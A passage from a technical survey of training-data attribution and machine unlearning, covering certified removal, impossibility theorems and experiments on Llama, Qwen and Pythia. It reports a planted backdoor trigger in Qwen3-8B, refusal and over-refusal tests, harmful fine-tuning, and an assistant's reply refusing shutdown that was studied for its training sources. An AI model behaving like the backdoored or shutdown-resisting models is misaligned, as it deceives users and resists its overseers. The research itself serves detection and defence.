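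This account explains why rewriting has a stronger effect than removal, but it doesn't fully explain why the effects of removal didn't match the predictions. Other examples may have had the same effect on the model, as with the two identical copies in the previous section. The mismatch may also arise because the influence scores describe a local response, whereas the test repeated all of fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues did not separate these causes. They warn that rewriting doesn't test the local prediction, because the rewritten example has a different gradient from the one used in the influence function. The success of rewriting shows that the ranking finds relevant examples, but not that it correctly predicts the effect of removing them.

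Applying the method to the refusal of harmful requests in the largest of the four models produced a similar pattern. On one set of harmful prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the original fine-tuned model scored 0.792, where higher is safer. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal gave 0.784, and so did deleting those that supposedly discouraged it, although the two deletions should have had opposite effects. Rewriting the first group as refusals raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for rewriting randomly chosen examples.

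But the rewritten data also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Its score on an over-refusal test fell from 0.516 to 0.252, while rewriting random examples lowered it only to 0.504. Luo and colleagues suggest this happened because the refusals they used to compute the influence scores covered too broad a range of behaviour.

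## Unlearning: a local operation judged against retraining

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data. A company might do this because a person has asked it to delete their records, because an attacker planted some of the data, or because the model has learned something dangerous. Unlearning can be used to argue for either attribution target. Retraining a large model after every request costs too much, so most methods adjust the trained weights instead, which makes the local response seem like the natural target. But a method is usually considered successful if the adjusted model is indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data.

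### The (ε,δ) definition

Because training is random, the standard compares distributions of models and not two particular sets of weights. Let A(D) be the random weights that training on D produces, and let Z be the forget set, the group of examples to delete. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained weights, the data and the forget set, and returns new weights. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the established definition. U achieves (ε,δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set Z and every set R of possible weights,

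Pr[U(A(D), Z, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D∖Z) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖Z) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε Pr[U(A(D), Z, D) ∈ R] + δ

Unlearned models have any given property of the weights about as often as retrained models do. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two rates, and δ allows a small additional difference. If both ε and δ are zero, the two distributions of weights are identical.

Suppose a test for traces of the deleted data wrongly flags 5% of models retrained without that data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the same test can flag at most 5.5% of unlearned models, so it is nearly useless. With ε = 1 and the same δ, it could flag up to 13.6%.

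The definition does not require the model to fail on the deleted examples. A retrained model may classify a deleted photograph correctly because it has learned from similar ones, and then the unlearned model should too. Forcing the unlearned model to make errors can even violate the definition. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) derives the smallest ε compatible with a given error rate on the deleted data. For example, if retrained models misclassify 10% of the forget set and a developer requires the unlearned model to misclassify 90%, then e^ε must be at least 9, which means ε must be at least about 2.2.

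### Turning an influence function into a removal step

For some models, a single local step can meet this standard. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed such a method for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. They call it certified removal because it comes with a proof that the result satisfies the definition. The method has three parts.

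**The step.** To remove z, they change the trained weights to

θ⁻ = θ̂ + H₋⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where H₋ is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining examples and the gradient includes z's share of the penalty. Guo and colleagues call this update an influence function, but it is the Newton step from the first section, which uses the curvature left after the removal.

**The bound.** For other convex losses the step is slightly off. At the retrained minimum, the gradient of the loss on the remaining data would be zero, so any gradient left after the step measures the error. Its length is at most

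4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where n is the number of examples, λ is the strength of the penalty, C limits the gradient of any one example, and γ limits how fast the curvature changes. The error therefore shrinks as the dataset grows. For squared error the curvature never changes, so γ is zero and the step is exact.

Even a small error can reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear regression in which each example determines one weight, as in the two-weight model used earlier. If the model is trained without an example, the corresponding weight is exactly 0, so a weight of 0.001 after deletion proves that the example was used. To hide such traces, they add a random linear term to the training objective before the original training. An observer then can't tell whether a small leftover gradient comes from the deletion or from the random term. With ε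 = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this noise must have a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the bound on the leftover gradient.

Every deletion uses up some of this protection, and the developer has to retrain when it runs out. On a million photographs of scenes, the method supported more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, each over 250 times faster than training again, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual examples use up more of the protection than typical ones, so *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adapts the amount of noise to the example.

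Retraining remains hard to beat on accuracy, even for losses with a single minimum. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, studied how close to the best possible loss on new data an unlearned model can get. If a developer deletes m of n examples from a model with d weights, the smallest achievable excess loss is roughly

1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2))

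Retraining from scratch gives 1/n + (m/n)². With 1,000 weights and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.998, so no method can do noticeably better. A method can have an advantage only when ε is much larger than d, and by then the guarantee hardly restricts anything. The algorithm that Regehr and colleagues use in that case usually returns a model close to the one trained on all the data. The reason to unlearn instead of retraining is therefore to save computation, not to get a better model.

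### Why the guarantee does not carry over to deep networks

The photographs in that experiment had already passed through a deep network trained on other, public images. Guo and colleagues certified only the linear classifier on top of it, and they say their method does not support non-convex losses.

The main obstacle is the second part of the method, because the leftover gradient measures the distance from the retrained model only if the loss has a single minimum. In the two-weight model without a penalty, the gradient on the remaining data is already zero at the trained weights, so the check would indicate perfect removal, although retraining from scratch ends at (1, 0). Even a slight penalty on large weights fixes this case, because it leaves a single minimum very close to (1, 0), and the Newton step reaches it. In a deep network, the usual penalty does not produce a single minimum. *Gaussian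 Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) assumes convexity for this reason, and leaves open whether its assumptions hold for models such as transformers.

*GUARD* (2025) notes that a language model's Hessian commonly has negative curvature in some directions, so developers have to add damping before they can use it to compute the unlearning step. Damping keeps the weights near their trained values, which suits the PBRF but not retraining.

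Researchers have extended approximate Newton steps to deep networks, according to the survey *SoK* (2026), but these results usually require restrictive assumptions about the loss. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) avoids assuming a convex loss by using noisy fine-tuning. The developer continues training on the retained data, limiting the size of the updates and adding random noise, until the starting weights have little effect on the distribution of results. The guarantee therefore doesn't require predicting how the old model would respond to a deletion. The noise usually reduces accuracy, and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to limit this by adding noise to one block of weights at a time.

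### Undoing examples or removing what they represent

So far, the aim has been to delete particular records. "Unlearning" can also mean removing dangerous knowledge, an artistic style or a hidden trigger, in which case the examples only illustrate what should be removed. Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for the two aims. Untraining undoes the effect of training on a specific forget set. Unlearning removes the behaviour or concept that the forget set represents, including what the model learned about it from other examples.

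They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because several other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong, because fewer stars remain. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", the model gets every circle and star wrong and the other shapes right.

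Each aim has its own retraining reference. If Z is the forget set and Z_full contains every training example of the behaviour, then

- untraining should match A(D∖Z)
- unlearning should match A(D∖Z_full)

In this terminology, the (ε,δ) definition above is a definition of untraining. The two aims are the same if the forget set contains every example of the behaviour.

Untraining can require little or no change to a model. If a forget set contains only ordinary examples with many near-equivalents, retraining without it gives almost the same model. *When unlearning is free* (2025) looks for examples with so little influence that a developer can skip them and save computation. Unlearning the behaviour behind the same examples would require a large change. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" is the opposite case. A model would give that label only if it had trained on the photograph, so untraining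 removes the prediction and may change nothing else.

Confusing the two aims causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted data in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when developers had found only some of the corrupted examples. The methods may have approximated retraining accurately, because a model retrained without the examples developers had found would still have learned from the other corrupted ones.

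The definition of unlearning was proposed only as a sketch. Developers can rarely list every example of a behaviour, and a language model's forget set may contain text that was never in its training data. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, draw on so many examples that removing all of them has no clear meaning.

### Methods that see only the forget set

Many practical unlearning methods for language models use only the trained model and the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses training by raising the loss on the forget set. The literature calls these methods "local", but they use less information than the local responses in earlier sections, because an influence function also uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data.

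In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that an unlearning method given only the trained model and the deleted data sometimes cannot match retraining. In one example, the model stores only the smallest positive example it has seen. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 9. Both produce the same model, 3. If we delete the 3, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. The unlearning method receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot match retraining both times.

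Radić and colleagues conclude that to support exact deletion, a developer must either store more in the model during training or keep some of the data. In their setting, if storing the smallest positive example takes 10 bits, then supporting exact deletion of any 20 examples takes at least 200 bits. Similar results hold for ridge regression, which has a single minimum, so this requirement is not caused by the shape of the loss.

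In their proof, different datasets lead to the same model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the same data lead to different models because the training order differs. Language model developers commonly train in stages, for example first on following instructions and later on refusing harmful requests.

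Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data determine. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A, with a penalty in each stage on moving away from the previous weights. Both then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent on the squared error. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between the two models' weights, the difference after t steps is

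Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where η is the learning rate and X contains the inputs of the forget set. In every direction that these inputs involve, M is positive and the difference grows exponentially. Yu and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the two models' predictions on a test set eventually exceeds a constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t), for some ρ above zero. A single retrained model can't be close to both, so unlearning must fail for at least one.

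A case with one prediction shows why. Suppose the label is 1, and the two models predict 0.9 and 1.1. Gradient ascent pushes each prediction away from the label, so the first falls and the second rises. If each step increases the error by 10%, the predictions after 25 steps are about −0.1 and 2.1.

The theorem doesn't rule out a good match after a few steps, and gradient ascent on a squared error eventually carries any model far from any sensible target. The theorem also assumes one retrained reference for both models, although retraining in stages would depend on the order. We could instead compare each model with a replay of its own stages without the forget set. The long-run conclusion would still hold, because the distance between two fixed references stays constant while the models diverge exponentially, but the argument about the first few steps would be weaker.

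### Experiments on Llama and Qwen models

Yu and colleagues tested whether the order of training matters within a few steps. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen language models, with about 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They put the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. They then ran one pass of unlearning on the refusal data, using gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

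The table gives some results for gradient ascent. The middle columns show how far the average log-probability of a refusal fell, and the last column shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Position of the refusal stage | Fall for Llama 8B | Fall for Qwen 14B | GSM8K change for Qwen 14B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 0.1 | +5.9 |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.4 | −7.5 |
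| Third | 8.2 | 2.7 | −22.5 |
| Last | 2.9 | −0.9 | +0.7 |

For both Qwen 14B and Llama 13B, the effect on GSM8K accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. Unlearning was also slowest straight after the refusal stage in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect.

The training order also affected how deep the unlearning went. Researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on two phrasings of compliance with unsafe requests and on a refusal, then unlearned one of the phrasings. This also suppressed the other phrasing in only two of the six possible orders, both of which began with the phrasing that was later unlearned.

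These differences are large, but they don't measure distance from retraining. The experiments did not include a model retrained without the refusal data, so we can't tell which order came closest, or how far apart the retrained models would have been. The larger models also had only one run per order. Repeated runs on the smallest Qwen model suggest that seeds matter little in the first few steps and more after that.

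Yu and colleagues summarise their findings as an "impossibility triangle". When training has several stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only gradients from the forget set, it works without knowing the training history, and it matches retraining. Their claim excludes methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or come with certificates.

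### The dispute over the word

Developers could respond to these results by giving up retraining as the standard, an option Yu and colleagues take seriously. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), by contrast, argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should mean only deleting a precisely specified forget set, with success judged by similarity to retraining. Teaching a model to refuse, suppressing a sentence or editing a fact would need other names.

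This conflicts with the terminology of Triantafillou and colleagues, although both groups want to separate much the same problems.

| Aim | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the effect of specified examples | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
| Remove a behaviour, given some examples | Unlearning | Suppression, editing, alignment or another specific term |

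The strongest case for keeping retraining as the reference comes from how people measure forgetting. Many tests reward a model for failing to give the original answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model can score perfectly on these tests by refusing every question, even though a properly retrained model might still give a partly correct answer.

Tests of a model's internals also need the retrained model as a reference. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, removed whole classes from image classifiers and then trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on the models' internal features. One method unlearned a CIFAR-10 class by giving its images random labels. The model then never predicted the class, but the probe still recognised it 92% of the time. The probe also reached 77% on a model that had never seen the class, so only the difference suggests a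 remaining trace. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, the probe scored 85% for the retrained model and 75% for the original, so without the retrained model for comparison, even perfect deletion would have looked like a failure.

Comparing individual predictions with those of a retrained model can also show why an unlearning method fails. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) finds that gradient ascent and random labels cause errors concentrated around the forgotten images, and traces these errors to training targets that conflict with what a retrained model would predict. It suggests replacing the random labels with the predictions of a small model trained on nearby retained images.

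Yoon and colleagues answer the objection that retraining is infeasible by separating the definition of a goal from the difficulty of reaching it. A developer who cannot retrain can use the best available substitute, such as a model saved before it was trained on the data, or call the work something other than unlearning. This is also a good answer to the impossibility results, because a standard that some methods cannot meet may still be the right one. But those results do show that when training has stages, "retraining without the data" must specify their order.

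### Using unlearning to estimate the effect of retraining

If an unlearning method comes close to retraining, we can use it for attribution. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. It estimates which group of training images, such as a class or an artistic style, contributed most to a generated image. Its target is leave-one-group-out retraining, in which a developer trains a new model on all the data except one group.

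GUDA instead starts from the full model and unlearns each group once. It fine-tunes the model to treat noisy versions of the group's images as if they came from similar retained images, while penalising changes to its predictions on the retained data. A group's score for a generated image is

ELBO(full model) − ELBO(model without the group)

where the ELBO is a computable lower bound on the log-probability that a model gives to the image. A high score means that the image becomes much less likely once the group is gone.

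On CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues compared the scores with retraining for 2,048 generated images and ten classes. GUDA picked the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of the images. Choosing the class that looked most similar gave 66.2%, and the best gradient-based method gave 71.6%. GUDA took about two hours, compared with 35 hours for the gradient-based method and 208 for retraining. With a different unlearning method, agreement fell to 61.9%, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the unlearning works.

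Agreement on the complete ranking of classes was much weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Some of the disagreement may be seed noise, because the reference used only one retrained model per class. In a harder test with 16 artistic styles, GUDA agreed with the reference on the top style for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for similarity. The reference in that test came from fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion with one style left out, rather than training it from scratch.

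Like the local methods, GUDA starts from the trained weights, but it aims to match the result of retraining, and its results are checked against retraining. This is possible partly because GUDA uses the retained data, so the impossibility results don't apply to it. Murata and colleagues warn against using it where deletion must be verified, because high agreement on the top class doesn't prove that a model has lost every trace of a group.

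### Which deletion aims need retraining

A promise that a model is as it would have been without someone's data must be judged against a model retrained without that data. A small local response is no evidence that the promise holds, as the two-weight model showed. The same standard applies to planted data, but the retraining should exclude all the planted examples, including any the developer hasn't found.

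The retraining standard also applies when the data gave a model a general skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on mathematical solutions taken from another company's model without permission. Making the model refuse the original questions would hide the source, but the model would keep its improved mathematical ability. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that ability, the unlearned model should lose it too, even if it is useful.

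Other aims, such as correcting a wrong prediction or stopping a chatbot from quoting a passage, concern what the existing model does, and a developer can state them without referring to a retrained model. Retraining can be too weak a standard for these aims. If several documents contain the passage, a model retrained without one of them may still quote it, even though that document's influence is completely gone. The developer should instead specify which outputs are unacceptable, which prompts and attacks the model must withstand, and which other abilities it must keep.

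When a developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, retraining is a meaningful reference if the developer can identify all the documents that taught it. Often the knowledge also follows from ordinary chemistry or biology texts that the developer wants to keep, so a model retrained on those texts might still be dangerous. In that case the aim is to limit what the model can do, and the tests should include attempts to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning.

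## Fine-tuned models and models released without their training history

Many people who study a model cannot retrain it from scratch. The developer of a language model may release its final weights but not the training code, the initial weights or the order of the data. Even with all of these, retraining may cost too much. People who cannot retrain the model can only perturb its final weights, which is a practical argument for the local response.

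### Three levels of access

Wei and colleagues distinguish three settings for attribution and point out that they differ in what the scores describe as well as in what the analyst can compute.

| Setting | What the analyst has | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm available | The training procedure, ready to run again | The algorithm's sensitivity to each example |
| Checkpoints available | Weights or gradients saved during training, with details such as learning rates | The path that training took |
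| Final model only | The finished weights | The final model |

The first two settings usually apply when developers study their own models, and the third when outsiders do. The Pythia models are one exception, since Chen and colleagues could replay parts of the models' training to study induction heads.

In all three settings, Wei and colleagues assume that the analyst has the training data. Further training requires the data for both of its runs, and influence functions require it for computing the curvature.

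Wei and colleagues measured sensitivity instead of contribution because of limited access. This makes sense for evaluating attribution methods, since it compares them with something that an analyst with the same access could compute. But the analyst may still want to know the contribution. Suppose that an outsider and the developer both ask whether a particular news article taught a model a false claim. The correct answer is the same for both, even though only the developer could retrain without the article to find it.

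Sensitivity is the right target for some questions, regardless of what the analyst can access. For example, someone who plans to fine-tune a downloaded model wants to know how its current weights will respond to new data, and a complete training history would be of little direct use.

### Attribution without the weights

Some outsiders have even less to work with, because many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns outputs. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied five restricted settings. In four of them, the analyst lacks the trained model and has one of the following:

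- the type of architecture and the ability to query the model
- the type of architecture only
- the ability to query the model only
- no information about the model

In the fifth, the analyst knows the model's full configuration but lacks the computing power to train it.

One solution is to train a proxy model on the same data and use it to compute gradients. An analyst who can query the original model can also train the proxy to imitate its outputs. In experiments, proxies with the same type of architecture as the original gave scores close to the original's, even when they differed in size. Proxies with a different type of architecture failed, even with access to the original's outputs.

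A proxy has its own random seed and path through training, so it can't be used to identify what was peculiar to the hidden model's run. Its scores apply to the hidden model only insofar as they reflect what models of that type have in common. A proxy is therefore better suited to predicting the average result of retraining than to explaining one finished model. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that the linear datamodelling score cannot evaluate attribution for a specific set of trained weights.

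They also found that models with no training on the dataset gave informative scores. These models contain no record of what any example contributed, so their scores must reflect relationships between examples, such as similarity, that the architecture or initial weights already capture.

Like Wei and colleagues, they assume that the analyst has the full training set. They point to growing legal pressure for openness, including a European Union requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, though a summary would not let anyone score an individual document.

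Ley and colleagues propose building attribution into the model instead. In their language models, which have up to 1.6 billion weights, each prediction is based largely on a few learned "prototypes". Training pulls each prototype towards a cluster of similar training examples. On average, the models were at most 2.5 percentage points less accurate than comparable ordinary models. An outsider can suppress a prototype and observe how the output changes, which tests what the prototype does in the finished model. But prototypes are linked to particular training examples by similarity, which does not show what any one example contributed.

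### Influence functions on large pretrained models

Developers who can't afford to retrain their own models are in much the same position as outsiders. Grosse and colleagues faced this problem in 2023 with four language models of 810 million to 52 billion weights. Earlier work had applied influence functions to models of at most 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues considered leave-one-out retraining too expensive and adopted the PBRF as their target, in the first large-scale application of this interpretation to language models.

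EK-FAC, an approximation to the curvature matrix, made the calculation possible. It treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects its estimate of the curvature in each direction.

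Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates against the PBRF for small networks and for the 810-million-weight model, where they could only approximate the PBRF by running an optimiser for many steps. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as a much slower standard solver did, and better than plain gradient similarity. They did not check the estimates against the PBRF for the three larger models, or against retraining for any language model.

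One text they studied was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-weight model, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Across the texts they studied, influence was usually spread over many passages, and a passage had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response.

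Grosse and colleagues conclude that role-playing behaviour of this kind comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The evidence is indirect because the refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated influence for smaller models that had only been pretrained. They say the results bear on why such a response was available before fine-tuning, not on why the assistant gave it. They also leave open how well the PBRF captures the effects of training that people want to understand.

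### Why fine-tuning might narrow the gap

In fine-tuning, retraining from scratch means starting again from the pretrained model and repeating only the fine-tuning. What the model learned in pretraining stays in place and is not attributed to any data. If there were several fine-tuning stages, the analyst must specify which to repeat and in what order. The pretrained weights are often public and the run is short, so an outsider with the fine-tuning data may be able to retrain the model this way.

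The two targets may also be closer together for a fine-tuned model. In the two-weight model used earlier, training started at (0, 0), and removing the second example left a gap of 1 between retraining from scratch and warm-start retraining. If pretraining has already brought the weights to (0.9, 0.9), fine-tuning on both examples still ends at (1, 1), but repeating it without the second example ends at (1, 0.9). The gap is only 0.1 because fine-tuning moved the second weight only that far.

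However, the example's whole effect on the second weight is now also 0.1, and the local response is still zero. The two targets are closer in absolute terms, but the local response still captures none of that effect.

A small change in a model's weights can also change its behaviour a great deal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2-7B on harmless examples and, separately, on harmful ones. Both runs moved the weights the same distance, 0.13. The model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after the first run and 91% after the second.

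To measure the gap directly, one would compare a local target with repeated fine-tuning for the same examples, averaging over enough seeds to separate the effects from noise. Wei and colleagues tested their fine-tuned BERT model only against further training. They used retraining from scratch as the comparison only for small networks trained on tabular data.

Even for BERT, the comparison would take roughly 19,000 GPU hours. The further training took about 1,000 in all, and the original fine-tuning, which would have to be repeated for every example and seed, was 19 times as long. Repeating fine-tuning is practical for a few groups of examples, but not necessarily for each example separately.

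Existing methods failed to predict the results of repeated fine-tuning in the MAGIC test on Gemma-2B. This is indirect evidence that the gap between the two targets can be large, but the test does not separate that gap from errors in the estimates.

### Do influence functions work on fine-tuned language models?

In the same 2024 study, Li and colleagues reached a largely negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones and checked whether each method ranked a harmful example first when the model gave a harmful response. The table shows how often each method did so for Llama-2.

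| Harmful share of the data | Gradient similarity | Influence function (iterative solver) | DataInf | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

At the lowest share, a random choice would be right 8% of the time, so two of the methods were systematically wrong. In one case, they ranked an explanation of linear regression as the most influential example for a response about insider trading. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the model safe, so the harmful examples as a group had caused the behaviour. The failure is therefore more serious than a mismatch with the researchers' expectations.

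The first of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that damping overwhelms the curvature, making the inverse close to a constant, 1/λ, in every direction. They attribute this to the curvature matrix's low rank, which means that most directions are flat. But low rank alone is not enough. With λ = 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a flat direction but about 0.9 where the curvature is 1. The approximation is good only if the directions that matter have little curvature compared with the damping. The similar results for gradient similarity and the iterative solver suggest that this may have been true, in which case the test provides little evidence about influence functions with weaker damping.

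The second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The influence scores were unstable as training progressed, while representation similarity worked consistently.

The third objection is that changes in weights do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour. For example, two weight changes of the same length made one model safe and another harmful. This objection is weaker than it appears, because an influence function multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of a measurement, which allows changes of the same length to have very different effects. The choice of measurement may be more important.

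### Removing a planted behaviour from Qwen3-8B

The group's 2026 study supports this. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 that taught it a hidden rule to give a particular wrong answer when a question was labeled "Review Set" and mentioned a "calibration protocol". Another 500 examples mentioned the protocol under a different label and kept the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the wrong answer it had been taught to 80.9% of test questions that met both conditions.

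For each method, Li and colleagues then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and repeated the fine-tuning with the same seed and settings. The table gives averages over three seeds. The "answer score" is the model's score for the planted answer, and the margin is that score minus the best alternative's score.

| Examples removed | Share of planted examples removed | Planted answers after retraining |
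|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11% | 80.9% |
| Gradient similarity, answer score | 22% | 79.5% |
| Similarity of representations | 49% | 56.8% |
| TracIn, loss on the full response | 50% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer score | 84% | 5.3% |
| All planted examples | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn worked as well as removing every planted example when it used the answer score or margin, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. It was much less reliable when it used the loss on the full response, and results varied widely between seeds. This is probably because most of each response was an explanation, which the planted examples had left unchanged.

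This is strong evidence that TracIn identified a group of examples that caused the behaviour, because the researchers checked it by retraining. It is not evidence for the local response at the final weights, because TracIn uses checkpoints saved during training, which puts it in the second of Wei and colleagues' settings. Gradient similarity at the final weights found few of the planted examples, and removing the examples it selected left the behaviour almost intact. TRAK, which adjusts for curvature by inverting a compressed approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix, did no better.

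The removals also show that the effects of the examples are not additive. If they were, removing 22% of the planted examples would have lowered the rate by about 17 percentage points, but it fell by only 1.4. Removing 75% was as effective as removing them all. Leave-one-out retraining would therefore probably have missed the planted examples, as with the handwritten zeros described earlier.

Representation similarity also did worse here than in the 2024 study. It selected harmless examples containing the trigger about twice as often as random choice did. In another test on Qwen3-8B, where some training examples had the right explanation but the wrong answer, it found those examples no more often than chance. Similarity can detect differences in subject and style, which separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones in the 2024 study, but it is much less useful when a bad example looks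 almost exactly like a good one.

### Using attribution to steer pretraining

Another way to choose between targets is to ask which decisions they improve. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues that developers should judge attribution by how useful it is for pretraining decisions. It proposes using attribution to discover general properties of useful data, which developers could then apply to new text without calculating influence again.

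This argument distinguishes what data has already contributed from what it would add in further training. Data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, and data that has contributed little so far may become useful after the model learns the prerequisites. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a data change by its effect on a chosen metric, given the current weights, the mix of training data and the remaining training budget. They add that the final weights don't retain all the information in the training path.

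This definition closely matches the choice facing a developer partway through a run, because it compares two ways of continuing training from the same weights. The effect of a single gradient step could be misleading if much of the training budget remains. For a developer who wants a rule for choosing data in future runs, the relevant comparison is between new models trained with and without the rule.

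Correctly ranking training documents by influence may not be enough to remove an unwanted behavior. Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a small Pythia model. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of individual tokens instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency. Whole documents were too large a unit because most of their text was harmless.

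Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say their position would be wrong if rules derived from attribution do no better on new data than ways of choosing text that need less computation, such as simple classifiers, when both are given the same total computation. That total must include the computation used to discover the rules.

This is a demanding test of whether attribution is worth using in pretraining, but it can't show which target is right for other purposes. A score might help a developer choose good data even if it doesn't accurately predict either the result of retraining or the local response. A method that correctly identified the documents behind a planted behaviour would be valuable to an auditor even if it never improved a training mix.
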